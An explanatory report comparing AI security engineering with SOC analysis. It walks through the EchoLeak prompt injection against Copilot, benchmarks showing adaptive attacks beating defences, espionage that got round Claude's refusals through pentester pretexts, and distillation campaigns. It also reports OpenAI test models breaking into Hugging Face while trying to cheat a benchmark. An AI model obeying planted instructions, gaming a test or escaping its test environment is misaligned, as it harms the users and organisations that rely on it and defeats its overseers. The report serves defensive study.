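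The engineer and the SOC agree on which events should raise an alert, such as one session requesting many customers' records. Some attacks are harder to spot: in its June 2026 account, Microsoft found that planted material could distort an agent's decisions over a long session although no single step looked abnormal. Detecting this requires software that examines the whole session, which most of the systems Microsoft tested lacked. The night analyst also needs instructions for switching off the card service without shutting down the whole assistant.

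### How a project differs from a shift

An engineer preparing the bank's assistant has a very different working week from an analyst in the bank's SOC.

| | Analyst's shift | Engineer's project |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Often a few minutes per alert, with many alerts a day | Weeks or months on one product |
| Deadline | Stop the intruder before the damage spreads | Fix serious weaknesses before the release date |
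| Product | Closed or escalated alerts, isolated machines, notes for the next shift | A threat model, design changes, repeatable tests, logs |
| Measure of success | Time from detection to containment | Attack success rates before and after fixes, serious weaknesses still open at release |

Unlike an analyst, who can't postpone an attack, an engineer who finds a problem can ask to postpone the release. The product's manager may refuse, especially if the problem turns up in the last week. The engineer should then record what remains unfixed and who accepted the risk.

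The engineer's success is also harder to judge than the analyst's. An analyst who investigates an alert often learns within hours whether it was real. If the bank's assistant runs for a year without an incident, the engineer's fixes may have worked, or nobody may have seriously tried to attack it.

### Harmful content and safety

Some of this work goes beyond security. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' case studies, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they checked an image generator for gender bias. In both cases, the product could do harm without an attacker, even if every password and permission worked as intended.

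Testers need different skills to judge these failures. They can answer yes or no to whether the bank's assistant showed one customer another's transactions, but they need judgement to decide whether it responded well to a customer who is desperate about debt. A flat refusal to talk to that customer could be the worst answer. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists about emotional harm, and chemists or virologists about help with weapons. They also recommend limiting testers' exposure to disturbing material and supporting them afterwards.

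A practical reason to separate the two kinds of work is that they need different skills and repairs. A security engineer can fix a leak by changing a permission, but improving the answer to a distressed customer may require retraining the model or passing the conversation to a person. Some researchers also want separate reward schemes for people who report AI flaws, and fear that forcing AI testing into cybersecurity's procedures would hold it back. Sinha and colleagues, however, favour merging the two kinds of red team.

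Companies organise the work in different ways. Microsoft describes its AI red team as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and wider harms. Anthropic's report has separate chapters for cyber abilities, harmful requests and the safety of agents. Child safety and mental health come under harmful requests, and prompt injection comes under agents, but this layout doesn't show whether different people did the testing. Any division will leave some findings that fit more than one category. In Microsoft's image test, for example, the harm was dangerous content, but the cause was a weakness in how the model handled pictures.

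## Hidden instructions in an email to an office assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. When an employee asks it a question, Copilot searches the mail, files and chats that the employee is allowed to open, then gives the question and the relevant passages to a language model. An outsider who can't log in to a company's Copilot can still get text into the material it searches by emailing an employee. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak private company data. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. Companies were already using Copilot by then, so Microsoft's testing had missed the flaw or failed to stop it.

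### How the email caused a leak

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the vulnerability's discoverers wrote an email containing an indirect prompt injection that read like advice to the employee. The email never mentioned AI or Copilot, and it got past the classifier Microsoft had trained to recognise such attacks.

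Copilot also had to retrieve the email, so the researchers made it long and repeated the instructions under headings on common office subjects, such as leave of absence. If an employee later asked Copilot about one of those subjects, the email could end up in the model's input next to passages from internal documents. The instructions told the model to put the most sensitive information it had in a web address.

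The attack then used an image to send the data out of the company. Browsers load images automatically, so if Copilot's answer includes an image whose address contains a secret, the browser sends the secret to that address. To prevent this, Microsoft removed outside links from Copilot's answers and allowed the browser to load images only from approved sites. The researchers wrote the link in a format that the filter didn't recognise, then used a Microsoft Teams service that was on the approved list and could fetch content from other sites. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it as a source, so the employee wouldn't see where the instructions had come from.

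The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's more detailed account the email has no effect until a question leads Copilot to retrieve it.

A conventional security tester could have found the gaps in the link filter and the list of approved sites. But those gaps would have been of little use to an attacker without the prompt injection, which made Copilot collect the secrets and put them in the address.

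### The repair, and whether anyone exploited the flaw

Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Gruss considered five months very long for such a flaw, and said it was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

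Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once. Microsoft told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding more safeguards, but didn't say what it had changed. Microsoft (2025) describes its usual approach in a later article on prompt injection. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, Microsoft blocked that way of sending data out and then looked for variants, such as leaks through links.

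EchoLeak has no known victims. Microsoft says it affected no customers, and Aim knew of none. CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June 2025, according to the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025). The evidence is fairly good, though much of it depends on Microsoft, which ran the service and had the most complete records.

Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's vulnerability database gives it 7.5. Both organizations rated the attack as easy to carry out and the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because it also includes a small loss of integrity and effects beyond the vulnerable component.

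### What an analyst would have seen

An analyst at a company under attack would have seen three normal events. An email arrived from outside. Copilot, which the company had approved, read files that the employee was allowed to read. The employee's browser then contacted Microsoft Teams, as office computers do all day. Microsoft's service sent the request to the attacker's server, so the company's own network logs might not have shown a connection to an unfamiliar address.

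The attack becomes visible only if someone can connect these events. In the example below, an employee has asked Copilot about annual leave.

| Record | What it would show | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's question | A request for the leave rules | The employee didn't ask for secrets or an image |
| Retrieved passages and their sources | An outside email next to internal documents | A stranger's text was in the same input as private data |
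| The model's full answer, before the browser displays it | An image with private text in its address | This is the attempt to send data out |
| Tool calls and web requests | A request through Teams for content from an outside site | This suggests that the attempt succeeded |

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity. This could include the model's full input and output, its use of tools, and its requests to other software. Failed requests are also worth an alert, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right. But an attacker could practise on their own Copilot subscription, and the victim's logs would then contain only the finished attack.

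A rule that flags any Copilot answer containing an outside web address with internal file text embedded in the address would work better than an alert for every outside email Copilot reads. Alerting on every email would overwhelm the SOC with false alarms. The AI security engineer can work out which records the rule needs, and the SOC can add the rule to its SIEM. Because Copilot is a hosted product, they can use only the records its supplier makes available.

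Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields, its prompt injection detector, to the Defender portal, where analysts can compare them with other alerts. This helps only if the detector recognises the attack, and the EchoLeak email got past a classifier built to detect prompt injection.

Ravia says that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. A company could still have reduced its losses by using Microsoft's sensitivity labels to restrict which files Copilot could use, because Copilot can't leak a file it can't read.

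### Why prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection

Many security staff compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. If a shop's website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types in the search box, a visitor who types part of a command could make the database reveal every customer's address.

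Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The website sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's words separately. The database treats those words only as something to look for, so a customer who searches for "drop table", which is a type of furniture but also a database command, gets a list of furniture.

A language model has no equivalent of that blank. Copilot's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email all reach the model as one series of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them. Developers can make this attack less likely to work by labelling the CV as data or training the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model still has no firm boundary between the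 recruiter's instructions and the applicant's.

The NCSC once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater powers on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises against using one where the remaining risk would be unacceptable.

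SQL injection has a good fix, but its history is still discouraging. Attackers were using it in the 1990s, and by David C's account it peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. It is now rare. Developers are adding language models to products as quickly as they once added databases to websites, and prompt injection has no complete fix for them to adopt later.

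### Defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on existing defences. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested fixed lists of old attacks or general methods that weren't designed to beat their defence.

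Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. A program proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

| Type of defence | How it works | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Marks outside text as data, or repeats the user's request after it | Two defences against prompt injection had success rates as low as 1% for fixed attacks, but above 95% for adapted ones |
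| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | The rate for one defence rose from 2% to 96% |
| Filters | Uses a separate model to detect attacks | Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three filters and 71% against a fourth |
| Hidden checks | Runs a secret test that an injection should disturb | One defence failed 76% of the time against attackers who didn't know how it worked, and 95% against those who did |

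Spotlighting, which Microsoft developed and recommends, was one of the defences that relied on added instructions. In a subset of tests that allowed a comparison between human and automated attacks, the contestants together succeeded in every case, while automated search succeeded in 69%.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers tested different defences in different ways. They also assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, and when testing the filters, they gave the attacking program the detector's scores. A criminal attacking Copilot might have neither advantage. But the EchoLeak researchers got past Microsoft's classifier just by writing the email as if it were for a person, so adapting an attack can take little effort.

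Filters still stop some careless attackers. Making them stricter is difficult because a good injection can look like normal office mail. One example from Nasr and colleagues was written as a note about a company policy that required deleting a certain file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. A filter that blocked such notes would probably also block many real policies.

In a June 2026 paper, He, Wang and colleagues say that many defences still look for known patterns of attack, when they should check whether an instruction is relevant to what the user wanted. A relevance check might have stopped EchoLeak, because putting company secrets in a web address has nothing to do with a question about annual leave. The note about rescheduling is harder to catch because it presents the deletion as part of the user's own task.

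Attack success rates in 2026 depend heavily on the product. VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from zero in a restricted coding environment to well over half in a graphical interface.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

Since no filter is reliable, an engineer can design the product so that a successful injection does little harm. Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. However, that guarantee applies only to the cases the defence's rule covers. Copilot's link filter was a fixed rule, but its developers had overlooked some ways of writing a link.

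Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as another example of the "lethal trifecta": an assistant can read private data, reads text from strangers, and has a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. Companies buy office assistants to work with private files and incoming mail, so the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. Copilot would lose access to internal files while reading a stranger's email. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also stop Copilot from checking a customer's email against the contract when an employee asks.

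CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, is more selective. One model takes the employee's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails and documents but can't use any tools. A stranger's email therefore can't add a step to the program. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action, so a rule can keep text from internal files out of external web addresses. The email could still make the second model write a misleading summary.

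This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. The 2025 CaMeL paper reports that an agent with this protection completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a common test for agents, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Someone also has to write the security rules and keep them up to date.

A simpler protection is to ask the user before the assistant does anything risky. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. This wouldn't have helped with EchoLeak, because browsers load images without asking permission.

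### Can a flaw in a model be patched?

Microsoft patched EchoLeak, so the route its discoverers used no longer works. Prompt injection remains possible, however, and Microsoft's guidance for developers recommends assuming that it is inevitable.

Microsoft has since disclosed other leaks in the same product, including *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824* in 2026. Neither required customers to do anything. The second involved command injection that let an outsider obtain information. Microsoft's descriptions are too short to tell how closely either flaw resembled EchoLeak.

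Confirming that a repair has worked is also harder than it was with GeoServer, where staff could resend the malicious request. In a 2026 article on hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft says it could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported. That is encouraging, but a slightly different prompt might still succeed.

Sinha and colleagues reply that conventional security has unpatchable flaws too. One is Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, which save time by predicting what a program will do next and starting the work early. An attacker can use traces of that work to read secret data. Another is in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to announce which internet addresses they can reach. BGP doesn't check whether those announcements are true, so one network can divert another's traffic. Too much of the internet depends on BGP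 for it to be replaced.

Security staff deal with Spectre and BGP by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding other layers of protection. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI and suggest recording the general weakness separately from each specific flaw. Conventional security already does this with two lists, CWE for types of weakness and CVE for individual vulnerabilities. EchoLeak has its own CVE number and falls under CWE-74, a broad category of injection flaws. Once Microsoft has fixed EchoLeak, an analyst can treat its entry as closed, but an engineer still has to plan for prompt injection.

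Cybersecurity also deals with unpatchable flaws, as in Spectre and BGP, so such flaws don't by themselves make AI security a separate field. They are more central to AI security than to cybersecurity, however, because many of the best-known weaknesses in AI have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues think AI has one advantage over BGP because AI products aren't yet tied to insecure designs. That advantage may not last if developers keep adding models to existing software as fast as David C expects.

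### Which failures vendors accept as vulnerabilities

A vendor's disclosure policy describes how outsiders can report flaws and which kinds qualify. Some vendors also pay for valid reports through a bug bounty. In December 2024, Microsoft offered $4,000 to $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, with higher awards possible for severe ones.

A flaw in conventional software usually means the program does something its specification forbids. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (tianpan.co, 2026) points out that an assistant's specification may amount to "respond helpfully to user input", so a bad answer isn't necessarily a bug. The vendor may also be unable to reproduce the answer.

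Microsoft rates prompt injections by their security impact. Under its November 2024 severity guide, an injection is critical if it can steal another user's data without any action by that user, and important if the user has to click. This distinction applies to EchoLeak, because the researchers' first version needed the employee to click a link, while a later version used an image and needed no click. If an injection only changes the model's answer, Microsoft treats it as a content issue and assesses it separately. Extracting the assistant's hidden instructions is out of scope for Microsoft, although 0DIN, another bounty programme, accepts reports of it.

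An injection that only changes an assistant's answer can still cost a company a lot of money. In its article on "Summarize with AI" buttons, Microsoft imagines a finance chief who clicks one on a blog post. Weeks later, the chief's AI assistant strongly recommends a certain supplier, and the company signs a contract worth millions. Under the 2024 guide, such an injection would apparently count as a content issue, even though the company lost more money than is lost in many data thefts.

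Other vendors' policies cover different flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often policies included or excluded some of these flaws.

| Type of failure | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
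| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, but vendors clearly prefer reports of failures that break a familiar security rule. Eight vendors excluded flaws with no demonstrated impact, and seven excluded results they considered expected behaviour. Google rejects jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI argues that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because they aren't separate flaws that it can fix directly.

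OpenAI and some other vendors exclude certain failures from their bounties but accept reports of them through another channel, usually without payment. Vendors whose policies don't mention AI may also accept reports of AI flaws under their general rules. For example, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, whose policy didn't mention AI, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code.

Piao and colleagues see a case for judging flaws only by their results, since a leak of customer data is equally bad whether it comes from SQL injection or prompt injection. That approach works well for EchoLeak but less well for harmful or false content, which often breaks no security rule. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the public incidents they linked to vendors in their sample, but only 5% of vendors accepted such problems as vulnerabilities. The incident database relies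 heavily on news reports, so it may overstate how common these problems are compared with security flaws that companies fix quietly.

These policies also affect who gets the report. Security staff usually handle a data leak, while a vendor may send a jailbreak to a separate AI safety team. If one company's assistant uses another company's model, the person who found the flaw may not know which company to contact. Piao and colleagues recommend that the assistant's maker either pass reports on or say whose model it uses. Under this recommendation, the bank with the customer assistant would decide before release who will contact the model's supplier.

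## Misuse of a model through ordinary accounts

A customer can type instructions directly to a model, whereas the EchoLeak researchers had to deliver theirs through someone else's email. Anthropic has described how spies and rival companies used Claude through customer accounts for purposes the company's rules forbid. An analyst checking Anthropic's servers for intruders would have found only customers logging in, because nobody had broken in.

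### Espionage with a coding agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

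Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as exploiting a weakness or using stolen passwords. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and get in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. It couldn't see work that the group did without Claude, so the true share may be lower.

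Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies testing clients' defences, and they divided the operation into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Real red teamers send similar requests, so a single prompt was little evidence of an attack.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

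### What Anthropic and the targets could see

Anthropic's staff and the targets' analysts had different records of the same attack. The table shows what each would typically have.

| Activity | Anthropic's records | A target's records |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Instructions to explore several organisations' networks at once | Many connections to its own servers in a short time |
| Using stolen passwords | Requests to test passwords, and Claude's reports of which ones worked | Failed and successful logins, perhaps from unfamiliar addresses |
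| Stealing data | Claude sorting records by their value as intelligence | Large database queries and data leaving the network |
| What is missing | Anything the attackers did without Claude | The prompts, and the attacks on everyone else |

Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually led it to detect the campaign. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person could type. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators worked out the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

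Banning attackers from Claude doesn't remove them from a victim's network. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its network access on to other teams for longer operations. Each victim's analysts therefore still had to revoke passwords, look for accounts the attackers had created and rebuild machines, much as at the federal agency. Most of the tools were free security-testing programs, which analysts would have seen before. Anthropic doesn't say whether any target had noticed the attackers before the company contacted it.

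### Few clues for other analysts to search for

Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing so few indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and file fingerprints that CISA released after the GeoServer intrusion. The 13-page report contains no list of them. Without a list, an organisation that Anthropic hadn't contacted couldn't easily check whether it had been targeted, and outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's account.

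Anthropic said in the original report that it had shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners. It doesn't seem to have answered the criticism directly, but it has since published more detail. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists indicators for a Russian espionage campaign and names the malware.

Indicators might not have helped much in the 2025 case, because a fingerprint of a free testing tool also matches the copy an organisation's own red team uses. The attackers' internet addresses would have been more useful, at least until the attackers changed them.

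The Russian campaign shows how quickly fingerprints can go out of date. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents rebuilt the malware until the product no longer recognised it. An analyst who searches for behaviour, such as a program reading saved passwords, is more likely to find this kind of malware than one who searches for a particular file.

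### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but a rival can use it to copy abilities that took years and a great deal of money to develop.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of distillation attacks on Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts.

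| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | How Anthropic identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and ways around politically sensitive questions | Technical details of the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and understanding of images | Technical details matched senior employees' public profiles |
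| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by agents | Technical details, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Sixteen million sounds impossible to miss, but the use of each account could look modest:

- Average use: 16 million exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts = about 670 per account.
- If the campaigns had lasted three months: about seven exchanges per account per day.

Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, so the three months are only an illustration. Seven exchanges a day wouldn't stand out for a programmer. Some accounts were much busier than that. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If there were fewer than 1,000, each had at least 3,400 exchanges on average, which is still only about 38 a day over three months.

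A limit on each account's use would therefore have been a poor defence, because one low enough to catch the average account would also have blocked many ordinary customers.

### How separate accounts become one campaign

Investigators can find such a campaign by looking for signs that one group controls many accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, had identical patterns of use and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic thinks the company was spreading requests across accounts to get more answers and avoid detection.

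Suppose 300 accounts each send 20 requests a day, or 6,000 in total. Each account looks normal on its own, but an investigator finds that the same 12 bank cards pay for all of them and that the accounts start and stop within minutes of each other. Nearly all the requests also target one narrow skill, with variations on a single demand to analyse some data and explain every step.

Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation. A company may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card, and people in the same office start work at about the same time. The bank's customer assistant would send the same instructions to its model with every question. An investigator who looked at only one clue would accuse many honest customers.

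Combining clues helps, but less than it would if the clues were independent. If one innocent group in 100 matched each of three independent clues, only one in a million would match all three. But a company that pays with one card probably also has staff who work the same hours, so innocent matches will be more common than that, and someone still has to read a sample of the prompts.

Recognizing this kind of misuse requires knowledge of models. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use those grades as rewards when training another model, but a SOC analyst might mistake the requests for a teacher's work. Other requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a developer worked examples to train on. The same knowledge helps an investigator interpret changes in use. When Anthropic released a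 new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Bans have a limited effect on distillation. Resellers replace banned accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing its distillation requests with other customers' traffic. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for the account types resellers abuse most, and shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. None of these measures can recover answers already collected, just as a company can't recall stolen weights.

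### How good the evidence is

The accusation against the three companies depends mostly on account records that only Anthropic can inspect, since it has published only summaries. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, and that industry partners had seen the same activity in some cases. But Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells a competing product and uses the campaigns to argue for limiting exports of advanced chips to China. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax don't seem to have replied publicly.

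People also disagree about how serious the alleged conduct was. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over where theft ends and normal industry practice begins. Fortune describes the accusation as breaking corporate law, while Anthropic's article says the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, and doesn't name a law. The fake accounts are easier to condemn than the training method, which Anthropic calls legitimate in other circumstances.

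Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek again in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The September report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, so it overlaps with the February accusations. But one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, the first of which appeared in April, so at least some copying took place after Anthropic's February announcement.

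### Who monitors customers' accounts

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigates misuse. It is part of Safeguards, which tries to prevent harmful use of the company's models. Automated systems flag suspicious accounts, and investigators work out what is happening and which other accounts are involved.

An investigator of this misuse works much like a SOC analyst, checking an alert, gathering context, looking for related activity, blocking the account and warning others. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts the activity of 832 banned accounts using ATT&CK, the catalogue that analysts use for intrusions. An experienced analyst could probably learn the job, but would need to understand what a model contributes to an attack and which of its answers are worth copying. Building the classifiers is closer to the AI security engineer's work.

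Investigators too find it difficult to decide which accounts matter most. The number of attack techniques an account used Claude for was a weak guide to risk. The median account in the study used it for 16, which might once have suggested a well-organised group. A better sign was asking Claude for help moving from one machine to another inside a network, which only 54 of the 832 accounts did. Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware.

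The share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The study includes only accounts Anthropic caught and had enough information about, so it can't show how many attackers went unnoticed.

Some misuse comes through a genuine customer's account. In its September report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole companies' AI keys from their software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The requests would have appeared under the name of the key's owner. That company's analysts could have noticed an unexplained rise in its AI bill if they had the usage records. Anthropic could have noticed that a normal business had suddenly started asking for help with break-ins.

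A provider can monitor how a model is used only when the model runs on servers the provider can observe. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights are public, can run it on their own machines without the developer seeing any prompts.

Blocking suspicious requests can also hinder defenders, who often need the same help as attackers. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved security staff continue higher-risk work. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI still monitors the approved users.

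### An AI-run break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a malicious dataset made one of the company's servers run code. The agents then collected passwords and keys and moved into several groups of internal servers over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets.

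Hugging Face detected the break-in by connecting several warnings that its monitoring software had separated from routine activity. Its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions, some of them decoys. They tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained many attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own servers and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

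Staff made familiar repairs, fixing the flaws in dataset processing, rebuilding the affected servers and replacing the stolen credentials. Elastic, which sells security software, points out that EDR and SIEM rules already existed for each type of behaviour. It has a commercial reason to say so, but the sequence it describes resembles the one at the federal agency, where attackers also entered through one exposed server and then moved to others.

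Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the attack, and it reported the break-in to the police. Five days later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had said the agents were its own models, which it had been testing. The models were looking for a way to cheat on a benchmark, and used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI detected the attack and contacted Hugging Face, which had already contained it.

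In this case, there was no spy or criminal whose customer account a provider could ban. For OpenAI, the lasting fix is better control of its test environment, which is part of an AI security engineer's job. Hugging Face's analysts had to stop the attack whoever had started it, so its origin made little difference to them while it was happening.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems by accident during security tests that summer. Most of the models in these incidents got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

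### The December 2026 network test

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models could break into a well-defended simulated company network without human help. The network, called Zero Energy, imitates the office systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute's staff deliberately left no way in, although they had planted one in an earlier test network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run.

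| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | About $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; a technical fault stopped another | About $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times in a row, which puts its true success rate on this network, under these conditions, above about 78% with 95% confidence. In April, the best model finished the easier network in only three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

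Several conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, though they had no passwords. The network had automatic security controls but no security team to respond, and it was smaller than most company networks. But the models had no internet access, and the institute thinks they can probably do more than the test showed.

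For analysts, the test's most important limitation is that it had no security team, so it can't show whether a SOC would have noticed the models or stopped them in time. It does suggest how little time a SOC might have. Thesis9 gives the fastest run as 5 hours and 18 minutes, less than one shift, though because of the setup error this may not include the time needed to get in from outside. The federal agency took 17 days to react after its first alert.

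Real attackers can already move this quickly. In one criminal case in Anthropic's September report, intruders went from one stolen developer key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the centre advises organisations to reassess their resilience now. By late September there had not yet been a large increase in attacks, and Martin noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the centre expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

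If that is right, analysts will look for many of the same signs but have less time to act on them. Since its weekend break-in, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes, any day of the week.

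## A language model that sorts alerts for analysts

Faster attacks leave analysts less time to read alerts, and many SOCs now use language models to help. AI security engineers have to protect those models too.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

The most detailed record of analysts using a language model comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024.

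The analysts mostly wanted explanations and help with writing. About 31% of queries were about commands, and typically an analyst pasted in a command found during an investigation and asked what it did. Another 22% asked for help writing or rewording text, such as an incident description, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer to get evidence and make the decision themselves. That may be right, but the analysts also had little reason to ask for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems or the internet, and the company barred analysts from entering confidential data. The model therefore had very little information about the customer or the machine involved, so its verdicts would have been of little use.

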